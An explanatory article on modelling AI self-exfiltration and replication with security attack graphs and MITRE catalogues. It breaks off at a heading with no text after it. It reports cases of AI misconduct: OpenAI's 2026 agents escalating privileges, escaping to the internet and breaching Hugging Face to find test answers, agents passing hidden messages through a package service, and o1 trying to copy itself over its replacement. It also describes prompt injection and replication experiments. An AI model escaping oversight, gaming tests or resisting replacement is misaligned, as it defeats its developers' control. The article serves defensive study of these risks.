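# Modelling AI self-exfiltration and replication as attack paths

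## What are self-exfiltration, replication and privilege escalation?

Self-exfiltration is when an AI model copies its own files to a place its operator does not control. Autonomous replication is when an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. AI safety researchers study both because a developer may be unable to switch off a system whose copies run on machines the developer cannot reach.

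To do either, the system would have to complete a series of steps, such as finding certain files, gaining access to another machine and moving a large amount of data. Human intruders breaking into a company's computers take many of the same steps, and computer security has methods for describing and rehearsing them. An attack path is one sequence of steps that leads from an attacker's starting access to its goal. An attack graph is a formal map of all the attack paths possible under a given description of a system, with the conditions each step requires. In adversary emulation, testers use the known techniques of a particular kind of attacker to see whether a defence holds. How far these methods apply to an AI system that copies itself is an open question, and the answer depends first on what there is to copy and where it is stored.

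### What a working copy needs

A language model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers, usually many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to text. To run the model, inference software has to load the weights into the memory of suitable chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and compute the response piece by piece.

A model in this state responds to text with text. To turn it into an AI agent, which can act over many steps towards a goal, a developer adds a harness (often called a scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes early agents of this sort, built around GPT-4 and Claude. The harness sent the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model wrote out some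 reasoning and named its next action, such as a command to run. The harness ran the command on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), added the result to the text and sent the whole text back to the model for the next step. In the simplest of these agents, this growing text was most of the agent's memory.

Copying an agent takes more than copying its model's weights. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a test machine and reproduce a model there, and counted an attempt as a success only if the new copy answered requests. For that, the machine needed the weights and the inference software. To keep acting as an agent, the copy also needed the harness and the original instructions. It also needed hardware that could run the model. The largest model they ran themselves, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has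 122 billion weights and ran on two H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B fitted on a single A100. An office desktop might have enough disk space for the larger model's files, but in most cases it would lack the memory to run them.

These parts need not sit on the same machine, and at an AI company they mostly do not. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes the usual arrangement as three separate computers. An inference server holds the weights and produces the model's text, a scaffold server runs the harness, and an execution server runs the agent's commands. The phrase "the machine the AI is running on" is therefore ambiguous. If someone uses Anthropic's Claude as an agent on a laptop, the agent's commands run on the laptop, but the weights stay in Anthropic's data centre. The laptop has no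 special access to them, so, as Redwood Research points out, the agent is no better placed to steal the weights than any other outside hacker.

### Getting out and making copies

The alignment researcher Jan Leike has proposed a rough test of whether a developer controls a model, which *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration* quotes: "is the model running on your servers". If it is running on someone else's, the developer can ask the owner of those servers to shut it down, but the owner may not answer or may not want to help. Leike also thought exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to track down. He allowed that a model might copy itself out either because it acts against its developer's intent or because a person inside or outside the company instructs it to, so self-exfiltration does not require a model with aims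 of its own. If a human thief copies the weights without the model's involvement, that is exfiltration but not self-exfiltration.

The discussion of replication has a slightly different origin, in work by Kinniment and colleagues, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. They used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for four abilities: making money, using money or other resources to get more computing power, installing the system's weights and harness on new machines and improving the system, and noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another. The agents of 2023 could complete only the easiest of twelve tasks related to these abilities. "Autonomous replication" on its own refers only to setting up working copies, whether or not the system can cover its costs or improve itself.

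Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative after a leak or theft, when the weights "may be readily available to the AI system" and it no longer has to extract them.

A model could therefore exfiltrate itself without replicating, for example by copying its weights to a storage server where no software ever loads them. Replication without exfiltration is more common in practice, because of the difference between open and closed weights.

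The developers of open-weight models, such as the Qwen models, publish the weights for anyone to download. An agent that runs on such a model can replicate without any exfiltration, because the weights are already public and it needs only a machine to run them on. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, most successful agents copied the weights from the machine they started on. Without anyone suggesting it, some instead found the same files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded them from there.

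The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets customers send text to the model through an interface (an API), so the weights have to get out before the model can run anywhere else. Air and colleagues also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since these could not transfer their own weights, the experimenters gave them the files of a Qwen model to install. Such a run is good evidence that an agent can break into a machine and get a large model working on it. But the agent has not reproduced itself, and the experiment did not test whether it could have obtained its own weights.

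If closed weights leak, whoever holds them can use the model much like an open-weight one, which is one reason developers guard them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a security researcher, explained that anyone with the weights can train away the limits the developer trained in, after which almost nothing prevents misuse.

### Permissions in an ordinary office

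Privilege escalation and lateral movement are older ideas than any of this, and an office network is the easiest place to see them.

In a hypothetical accounting firm with a few dozen staff, each employee has an account, which is an identity that the computers recognise once the employee has logged in. Each account carries permissions. The bookkeeper's account can open the invoices on a shared server, but it cannot open the payroll records on a different server or install software on the bookkeeper's own laptop. The administrator's account can do nearly all of these things. Programs have accounts as well. The program that makes nightly backups has an account that must be able to read almost every file in the firm, though no person ever logs in to it.

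An intruder who gets the bookkeeper's password and wants the payroll records can at first only read invoices and look around. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those that came with the account, such as administrator rights on the laptop. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' methods, observes that attackers can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access but need higher permissions to achieve their objectives. Lateral movement means going from one machine or account to another in the same network, here from the laptop towards the payroll server. According to MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, reaching the target often takes several such moves, and an intruder may make them with genuine credentials.

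In a real intrusion, the two tend to alternate. An intruder who gains more rights on one machine may find a password that works on a second, where they again start with limited rights and look for more. The sequence of steps, from the bookkeeper's password to the payroll records, is an attack path.

### The analogy with an AI agent, and where it first fails

An AI agent, like the bookkeeper, acts through an account with limited permissions. In this example, the agent's operator lets the account read a body of code and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what those programs can affect. The account has no permissions on the inference server that holds the agent's weights. To copy itself, the agent would have to gain permissions it lacks, move to a machine that can read the weights, send them out, and find somewhere to run them. The first two steps are privilege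 escalation and lateral movement in the ordinary sense, which is why the tools of network security look applicable.

AI agents have already taken steps of this kind outside a staged exercise. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that its models, during an internal test of their hacking skill, had carried out "a series of privilege escalation and lateral movement actions" in the company's research environment until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the models were looking for the answers to the test. They were not trying to copy themselves, so the incident is evidence about the intermediate steps of an attack path, but provides little evidence about self-exfiltration or replication at its end.

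The analogy assumes that the agent starts out without the permissions it needs, which is sometimes false. Some research requires an agent to work directly on model weights, and then the weights may well be on the execution server, where the agent's commands run. Redwood Research treats this as the simplest story of self-exfiltration, in which the agent has legitimate access to the files and copies them to a machine elsewhere without escalating its privileges. The agent could still be hindered if the connection out of the server is too slow for files of that size, or if it has no outside machine to send them to. The bookkeeper's counterpart here is a payroll manager who steals the payroll, whom security specialists would call an insider.

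An agent can also start a copy of an open-weight model without exceeding its permissions. If a company lets an agent rent cloud computers for its work, for example, the agent could rent one more than the work requires, then download a public model and run it there. Two of the abilities in the definition of ARA, making money and buying computing power, do not require intrusion either, since the agent could earn the money through freelance work instead of crime. Air and colleagues note that demonstrations of replication before theirs gave the agent access to the target machine from the start. Those agents therefore did not need to escalate their privileges.

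Some actions fall between using a permission and exceeding it. OpenAI's later account of the July events, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how agents had access to an internal service for installing software packages. They first used it to leave files as messages to one another, which nobody had intended, and only some weeks later gained administrator rights over it. Gaining those rights was clearly privilege escalation, but leaving the messages is harder to classify, because permissions record what an account can do and little about its purpose.

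### Could it, and would it?

Capability is what a system can do when told to, and propensity is what it tends to do without being told. Most published work on replication measures capability, and some of its methods make sense only for that purpose. When the models that Kinniment and colleagues tested refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the model continue. This happened ten times in one run, a simulated attempt to trick a student out of a password. Air and colleagues left refusals out of their success rates, which removed 77 of 124 runs for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Both choices are reasonable for measuring what a system could do for someone who had trained its refusals away, but they help little in predicting what it would do on its own initiative. Refusals are not good evidence of that either, since a model might turn down a blunt request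 to copy itself and still do so in the course of some other task.

There is less evidence on propensity, and it is harder to interpret. In *openai o1 system card*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a result that OpenAI published in December 2024 for its model o1. Testers had planted memos, supposedly from o1's developers, describing the model as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model. The files were fake, so the test could not show whether o1 was able to exfiltrate anything. The 2% figure is also not an estimate of how often o1 would try this in ordinary use, without a scenario designed to invite it. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is better evidence in one respect, because no human directed the agents to leave their sandbox, but it shows a readiness to break rules for the sake of a test score. It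 is unknown whether the same agents would have copied their own weights if that had helped their score.

Leike drew the distinction in terms of alignment, arguing that once a model is able to exfiltrate itself, its developer has to make sure that it would not try to. A map of attack paths can show that there is a route from an agent's account to the weights, but not whether the agent would try to use it. The route exists even if the agent would never take it or lacks the skill to follow it.

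## How does an attack graph work, and what can it calculate?

An attack graph consists of nodes, usually drawn as dots, and edges, the arrows between them. In the most literal version, a node is a situation an intruder may be in, and an edge is a step from one situation to the next. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before the intruder can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, breaking into an accounting firm's payroll server might require a connection to it and a flaw in its software, and the effect would be control of the payroll program.

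Researchers have not agreed on what the nodes and edges of an attack graph should represent. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, found that some used nodes for the state of the network and edges for the attacker's actions, some did the reverse, and some used nodes for both. This choice largely determines how big a network the method can handle.

### Attack trees and privilege graphs

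The simplest relative of the attack graph is the attack tree. The idea predates Schneier (1999), and *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, credits the first threat tree to Weiss. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier explained it with the example of a safe. The root of the tree is the goal, opening the safe. Below it are four ways to get there: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly. Learning the combination branches further, until each branch ends in something an analyst can judge on its own. When any one of the branches below a node is enough, it is an OR node. An AND node requires all of its branches. To overhear the combination, for instance, a thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it.

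The calculation runs from the bottom of the tree to the top. Suppose the analyst marks every bottom step as possible or impossible. An OR node is then possible if any of its branches is, and an AND node only if all of them are. The analyst can calculate costs in a similar way. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs as much as all its branches together. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, at $20,000. If better pay raises the price of that bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead.

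An analyst draws such a tree by hand, so it contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier advised analysts to pass it to other people and keep adding to it, possibly for months.

A few years earlier, Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph* had started from permissions instead of goals. Each node in the graph is a set of permissions, and an edge from one node to another means that anyone who can obtain the first set can also obtain the second. A computer can quickly check whether the bookkeeper could end up with the payroll manager's permissions by looking for a path from the bookkeeper's node to the payroll manager's.

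Many of these edges are not flaws. In Unix, the operating system in Dacier and Deswarte's examples, a user going on holiday could let a colleague log in as them without revealing a password. This is probably safer than sharing the password, but it still adds an edge, because an intruder who takes over the colleague's account gets the user's account too. Scanning the machines for software flaws would not reveal this edge.

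Each edge in a privilege graph starts from a single node, so it is awkward to represent a step that has two separate requirements. A tree can represent such a step with an AND node, but a strict tree has to repeat any step that several routes share. An attack graph can represent steps with multiple requirements and let several routes share a step without repeating it.

### From an inventory to a graph

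Around 2002, security teams drew attack graphs by hand, which Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) called tedious and error-prone in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. Sheyner, Wing and others automated the work that year with a model checker, a kind of program better known for finding faults in hardware circuits. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint their paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

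In this method, each node is a snapshot of the whole network: the intruder's permissions on every machine, the connections between machines, and the flaws on each. The analyst supplies a starting snapshot, a list of attack steps with their preconditions and effects, and a condition that should never arise, such as the intruder having administrator rights on the database machine. An ordinary model checker looks for one sequence of steps that leads to the forbidden condition, but Sheyner's team modified theirs to return all such sequences. They proved that the resulting graph includes every successful attack the model allows, and only snapshots from which the intruder can reach the forbidden condition. The proof does not cover attack steps that the analyst left off the list.

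Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, broke the snapshots up into separate facts. Their tool takes six kinds of input:

- known flaws, which a scanner on each machine matches against public databases
- the programs on each machine, with the permissions they run under
- the connections that firewalls and routers allow
- the people who use the network, and their accounts
- general rules about how attacks work
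- a policy on who may read or change which data

A rule has the form L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ, which means that if L₁ to Lₙ are all true, L₀ is true. The rules describe general methods of attack rather than individual flaws, so they rarely need to change when someone discovers a new flaw.

Suppose the accounting firm uses a tool of this kind. The intruder has no password this time and starts on the internet. The bookkeeper's laptop has a mail program with a flaw through which an outsider could take it over. The payroll server and the backup server accept connections from the laptop, but not from the internet. Each server runs a program that anyone able to connect could take over, again because of a known flaw. The payroll program can read the payroll records, and the backup program can read its copies of them. Under the policy, only the payroll manager may read either. From these facts, the tool would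 proceed as follows:

1. The flaw in the mail program satisfies a rule about programs that outsiders can attack. The tool adds a new fact: the intruder can control the bookkeeper's account on the laptop.
2. Someone who controls a machine can use its connections, so the intruder can contact both servers.
3. Both servers run a flawed program that the intruder can now contact. The intruder can therefore control the payroll program and the backup program.
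4. Whoever controls a program can read the files it can read. The tool derives that the intruder can read the payroll data, and it does so twice, once through each server.
5. No rule produces anything new, so the tool stops and compares its list of facts with the policy. The intruder's access to payroll data is not on the list of permitted access, and the tool reports a violation.

The graph records this process, and researchers call this type a logical attack graph. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, describes its two main kinds of node as facts and derivations. Some facts come from the inventory, and the tool derives the others. A derivation is one application of a rule. It is an AND node because all its conditions must hold, while a derived fact is an OR node because any one derivation is enough (*Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs*,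 2019). In the office example, control of the payroll program needs both a connection and a flaw, whereas access to the payroll data needs only one of the two servers.

Ou and colleagues tried the tool on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but only one led to a violation of the policy. An attacker could exploit the other three only from an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They patched the one flaw and left the others, which avoided restarting machines that had been running for months. This was sensible if the users really were trustworthy. If the attacker had been a dishonest employee, the tool could have given a different result for the same network.

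The 2023 survey still lists MulVAL and its extensions as a popular choice for generating attack graphs, and *ATAG* (2025) uses MulVAL for applications built on AI agents.

### An intruder who never loses access

The office example contains six derived facts: control of the laptop, a connection to each server, control of each server's program, and access to the payroll data. Each can be true or false, so there are 2⁶, or 64, combinations. A hundred facts would give about 10³⁰. Most combinations could never occur, but a method based on snapshots still has to work through every one that could.

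This difficulty already appears in the paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint. For a network with two target machines and four kinds of attack step, the program took about five seconds. The researchers then added two machines, four kinds of step and some new flaws. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. Model checking took only five minutes of that, and the rest went on a graph-building procedure that the team expected to improve. But the number of snapshots can still grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Ou, Boyer and McQueen reported in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* that this was a serious problem even for moderate-sized networks.

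The usual solution is to assume that attacks are monotonic, meaning that nothing the intruder does removes a precondition for a later step. An intruder who gains access to a machine therefore never loses it. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik built a graph algorithm on this assumption in 2002. Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche had already used a similar idea in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (1996), where they compared a network to a maze whose doors cannot be closed once they are open.

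If access is permanent, the tool has to establish each fact only once and can ignore the order of the steps. Suppose an intruder can break into ten servers in any order. A snapshot graph needs a node for every possible set of captured servers, 1,024 in all, while a graph of facts needs ten. In general, the number of facts is polynomial in the size of the network, so doubling the network multiplies the work by a fixed factor instead of squaring it or worse.

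In practice the difference was large. In March 2005, Lippmann and Ingols found no system that had analysed more than 20 machines, although large organisations have networks of 10,000 to 100,000. Later that year, Ou and colleagues reported analysing 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds on an ordinary PC. However, they had created both the network, which consisted of three types of similar machine, and the list of permitted connections for the test. Lippmann and Ingols considered such lists very hard to obtain for a real company, where a single firewall may have thousands of rules.

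Some attacks do not fit the assumption. Lippmann and Ingols give the example of denial of service, in which the attacker crashes or overloads a machine. An intruder who crashes the payroll server can no longer read its files, but in a monotonic model the intruder keeps that access. The model also omits the possibility that an intruder who changes the administrator's password may be discovered and locked out the next morning. Both omissions overstate what the intruder can do, which in a security analysis is usually better than understating it.

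The fixed list of connections can cause the opposite error. Because the tool works out the connections in advance, the graph may miss paths that open when an intruder takes over the firewall and changes its rules. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objected that monotonic methods cannot represent real-world situations, and proposed rules that let an attack undo earlier gains. These rules make the model more realistic but the calculation harder again.

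### Goals, paths and cuts

A finished graph first shows what an intruder can reach. To check the effect of flaws that nobody has found yet, an administrator can add an imaginary flaw to the inventory, run the tool again and see whether the policy still holds. Ou and colleagues did this for a constructed network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of program. Testing one imaginary flaw in each program took 12 seconds, and testing flaws in every pair of programs took 273 seconds. If no single imaginary flaw leads to a violation, the network can withstand the discovery of any one new flaw of the kinds in the model. However, their tool, MulVAL, could handle only 84% of the listed flaws in Red Hat Linux. The ones it could not handle included flaws that leak or corrupt information without giving the attacker further permissions.

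A graph can also be used to find the shortest path to a goal. The simplest measure of length is the number of steps, but a path with few steps is not always quick or easy. Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, therefore searched for paths that had a high probability of success or took little effort. Dacier and colleagues assigned an average time to each step and calculated how long an attacker would take, on average, to reach a target. In one of their examples, an ordinary user could obtain a certain account in a single step that took a week on average. When they included all the other routes, the average fell to 0.31 weeks, or about two days, mainly because of a path with six steps.

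For the network's defender, the most useful result is probably a cut, a set of fixes that blocks every path to the goal. The accounting firm's intruder needs the flaw in the mail program and one of the two server flaws, so fixing the mail program is a cut, and so is fixing both server flaws. The second cut is minimal, meaning neither fix is enough without the other, but it is not the smallest, because the first takes only one fix. It may still be the better choice, for example if the bookkeeper cannot work without the old mail program.

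A minimal cut is easy to find. A program can start with every available fix and discard them one at a time, keeping a fix only if a path reopens without it. Finding the smallest cut is much harder. The Longstaff and Wing paper proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. It is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which treats each path as a set of steps and looks for the smallest collection that includes at least one step from every set. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, used standard approximate methods, and Jha and colleagues gave one with a guaranteed limit on its error. A cut with one more fix than necessary is usually acceptable to a security team.

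An attack graph that omits steps available to an attacker can lead to ineffective recommendations. Lippmann and Ingols describe a tool from George Mason University that recommended removing a file-copying program from a web server, because the modelled attack could not continue without it. But an intruder in control of the server would have had several other ways to fetch files, none of which were in the model, so removing the program would have done little to protect the network.

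### Adding probabilities

So far we have treated each step as either possible or impossible. But some steps are much more likely to succeed than others, and an administrator with a limited budget needs to know which. Suppose the accounting firm's intruder has a 0.5 chance of taking over the laptop. From there, the intruder tries both the attack through the payroll server, which succeeds with probability 0.4, and the one through the backup server, which succeeds with probability 0.3.

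The payroll route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the backup route with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The two routes are not independent. If they were, both would fail with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, and the intruder would reach the data with probability 0.32.

But the two routes share their first step. If the intruder fails to take over the laptop, both routes fail together, and the calculation above ignores this. The correct way is to count the laptop once. Given control of it, both server attacks fail with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.58. The intruder therefore reaches the data with probability

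0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.29.

The error is small here, but it grows with the number of routes. With ten routes through the laptop, each with a 0.4 chance of success after the first step, the correct probability is just under 0.50, but treating the routes as independent gives 0.89. The correct probability can never exceed 0.5, however many routes there are, because they all require the laptop.

*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) criticises simpler measures, such as the number and length of paths, for ignoring dependencies of this kind. A Bayesian attack graph accounts for them by giving each node a table of its probability for every combination of states of the nodes that lead to it. If the intruder has the laptop, the probability of controlling the payroll program is 0.4 and the probability of controlling the backup program is 0.3. Without the laptop,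 both are 0. The payroll data is an OR node, so its probability is 1 if the intruder controls at least one program and 0 otherwise. Both routes to the data share a single laptop node, so every calculation treats the attack on the laptop as having the same outcome for both.

*Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) describes three calculations on such a graph. The first is the probability that an attacker reaches a given node, which is 0.29 for the payroll data.

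The second is how that probability changes with evidence of an attack. If the administrator discovers that an intruder has the laptop, the figure for the payroll data rises from 0.29 to 0.58. Evidence about a later step also changes the probability of earlier ones. If the administrator learns only that nobody has taken over the payroll program, the probability that the intruder ever had the laptop falls from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The probability that the backup route succeeded then falls too, from 0.15 to 0.375 × 0.3, or about 0.11.

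The third calculation is how much the answer depends on each input. Halving one probability at a time gives:

| Change | Correct probability | With independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.290 | 0.320 |
| Laptop takeover, 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.168 |
| Payroll attack, 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.220 | 0.235 |
| Backup attack, 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.260 |

Making the laptop safer helps most, since both routes need it.

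Doing these calculations exactly is NP-hard, so it is slow for large graphs. According to the 2016 paper, exact calculation is practical only up to roughly 100 to 1,000 nodes, depending on how densely the nodes are connected. For larger graphs, analysts have to approximate, for example by simulating many attacks and counting how many succeed.

A Bayesian graph can still contain assumptions of independence. In the example, the two server attacks are treated as independent once the intruder has the laptop. But if both servers run the same software with the same flaw, an intruder who fails against one will probably fail against the other. In the extreme case, where the backup attack succeeds only when the payroll attack does, the second route adds nothing to the probability, which is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. An analyst can account for the shared flaw by giving it its own node, but only if they know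 the flaw exists.

The figure of 0.29 also depends on the intruder trying both routes. Sheyner's team instead assumed that the intruder always chooses the best available step, and calculated the probability of success in this worst case. In their small network, the intruder wanted to reach the database machine without setting off an alarm, and the best strategy succeeded with probability 0.2. An extra sensor on the connection between the two target machines reduced this to 0.025, while one on the database machine reduced it only to 0.16.

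The researchers acknowledged that they chose the detection rates arbitrarily, so 0.2 is not an estimate of anyone's real risk. The comparison between the two sensors is more useful because it may hold for a range of plausible rates, and an analyst can test this by varying the rates. To estimate the actual chance of a break-in, an administrator needs measured rates for each step, which the graph cannot provide.

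## How do the MITRE catalogues describe attacks, and whom do they take the attacker to be?

An attack graph can include only the steps on the analyst's list. MITRE publishes two catalogues of such steps. ATT&CK covers intrusions into computer networks in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Together they list many of the steps an AI agent would need to copy itself, but both assume the attacker is a person or group outside the organisation.

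### How ATT&CK is built

MITRE first developed ATT&CK for exercises in detecting intruders. In 2010 MITRE set up a research programme on part of its own corporate network, where one team came to imitate known hacking groups while another tried to detect them. The two teams needed common names for what an intruder does. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, date the first version to September 2013 and the first public one, with 96 techniques, to May 2015. Version 20, the current one, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). Mobile phones and industrial control systems have separate, smaller catalogues.

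The catalogue's top level consists of 15 tactics, the purposes an intruder may have at a given moment, such as privilege escalation, lateral movement or exfiltration. A technique is a general method of achieving one of these purposes, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the tactic the "why" of a technique. A procedure is the way a particular intruder has carried out a technique. For example, if someone emails the accounting firm's bookkeeper a malicious file disguised as an invoice, the tactic is Initial Access, the technique is Phishing, the sub-technique is Spearphishing Attachment, and the procedure is the use of that specific email and file.

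MITRE displays the techniques in a matrix with one column for each tactic. Some techniques appear in several columns because they serve several purposes. For example, Valid Accounts (logging in with a genuine account) appears under initial access, privilege escalation and stealth, among others.

MITRE bases the entries on what real intruders have done. Strom and colleagues give the example of a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Administrators run it often, but it is in the catalogue because intruders have also used it to learn about their surroundings. An action can therefore have an entry without being suspicious in itself. Relying on past cases keeps the catalogue close to real threats, but a step that only an AI system would take will normally have no record until an AI system has taken it.

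Defenders often measure themselves by coverage, meaning the share of techniques they can detect. Strom and colleagues warn that covering the whole catalogue is unrealistic, and that even covering one technique is hard to define, because an intruder can carry it out in many ways. A defender who watches for the network-settings command will miss an intruder who gets the same information with a different tool. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* summarise a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high coverage hid such gaps. Tests of AI agents can mislead in the same way, since an agent that fails at one procedure may succeed at another that counts as the same technique.

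### Why the matrix is not an attack graph

The columns of the matrix only roughly follow the order of an intrusion. In the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees points out that attackers skip columns and go back to earlier ones, and calls the matrix "a vocabulary, not a checklist". Unlike an attack graph, the matrix does not show which technique makes another possible.

On one route to the accounting firm's payroll data, taking over the bookkeeper's laptop through its mail program would be Exploitation for Client Execution, taking over the payroll program would be Exploitation of Remote Services, and reading the records would be Data from Local System. The other route, through the backup server, gets the same three labels. Someone who had only the labels could not tell that there were two routes, that both went through the laptop, or that fixing the mail program would block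 both. Those facts depend on which machines accept connections from which others, which is specific to the firm's network.

ATT&CK's labels are useful because they apply to any network. Investigators of different break-ins can use the same terms, and defenders can look up an attacking group's usual methods and rehearse against them. An analyst building an attack graph can take the names of steps from ATT&CK but has to work out the conditions for each step separately.

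### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that MITRE created ATLAS because the older security models, though still essential, miss some of the attack paths that AI introduces. Version 2026.07 of the catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means gaining access to a model, from use of a public interface to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack on the model, for example by poisoning it or training a substitute to practise on.

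Five of the tactics are especially relevant to self-exfiltration and replication:

| Tactic | Added to ATLAS | What the adversary is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | January 2022 | Steal AI files or information about the AI system |
| Privilege Escalation | October 2023 | Gain higher permissions |
| Credential Access | October 2023 | Steal account names and passwords |
| Command and Control | April 2024 | Communicate with compromised AI systems to control them |
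| Lateral Movement | October 2025 | Move through the victim's AI environment |

ATLAS has had tactics for command and control and for lateral movement since October 2025, so the claim in some 2026 commentary that it has neither is out of date.

ATLAS also labels its techniques by maturity, as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Searching a company's technical blogs for details of its AI is labelled Feasible, searching preprint sites for its research papers is Demonstrated, and acquiring publicly available AI files is Realized. The labels imply that MITRE will list a technique in ATLAS before any real attacker has used it. This suits self-exfiltration better than ATT&CK's reliance on past intrusions, because most evidence about self-exfiltration comes from experiments.

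The attacker in ATLAS, however, is someone other than the AI system. The descriptions of all 16 tactics begin with "The adversary is", followed by something the adversary does to an AI system or with one. The entry for lateral movement describes AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Another entry, *Triggered*, describes a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the instructions take effect later, when a user does something that activates the agent. The agent then performs the harmful action on behalf of an outsider.

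The exfiltration tactic fits an outsider who steals a model's weights. An analyst could extend it to a model that sends out its own weights, but the model would then be both the attacker and the stolen asset. Some newer catalogues avoid this difficulty by treating the AI system as the attacker from the start.

ATT&CK has much the same point of view. Strom and colleagues describe its subject as the behaviour of "external adversaries", which does not obviously include an agent working inside a company with its own account. The October 2026 version added several entries on AI, in which the AI is again either the target or the tool. Rees lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new techniques, and the new campaigns MITRE describes include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

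### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest public attempt to describe AI-assisted attacks in ATT&CK's terms. It covers 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein summarised what each user had done with Claude, picked out the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 of that version's tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

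Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Some 69% developed tools with it, mainly malware, and 84.4% used it for what version 18 called Defense Evasion, which includes disguising malicious files and disabling security software. In April 2026, MITRE split this tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, bringing the total to 15 tactics (*Updates*, 2026). Privilege escalation made up only 2.4% of the observations (roughly 330 cases) and lateral movement 0.7% (roughly 100). Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement.

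An agent that starts without access to its own weights would need both of these rare steps to reach them. The low figures measure what people sought from Claude, so they are not evidence that AI systems are bad at either step. Those people may have preferred to move through a network with ordinary hacking tools or another company's model, or they may have tried to use Claude for it and Claude refused.

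The way Anthropic chose the accounts further limits what the figures can show. The sample includes only users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it knew in enough detail to match to techniques, so attackers who hid their purpose well are missing. Accounts with long and varied records were probably easier to match than accounts with a few isolated requests, which may have raised the median of 16 techniques per account. The corresponding shares among all attackers who use AI could be quite different.

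Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or possible consequences were. They added these three parts instead of multiplying them so that, for example, working malware with no known victim would still receive a substantial score. The score ranks cases by how much they should worry a defender and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

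The number of techniques an account used only weakly predicted its risk score (r = 0.27) and explained about 7% of the variation. Users' technical skill was a similarly weak predictor, and whether they used Claude through a chat window, an API or a coding agent made no detectable difference.

The type of technique mattered more than the number. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of this gap may come from the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues also score individual techniques and give lateral movement one of the highest weights. The weak correlation between score and number of techniques is harder to explain by the scoring method. It suggests some doubt that an attacker becomes much more dangerous simply by using more of the matrix, although the measure of danger is Anthropic's own judgement.

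### The GTG-1002 campaign

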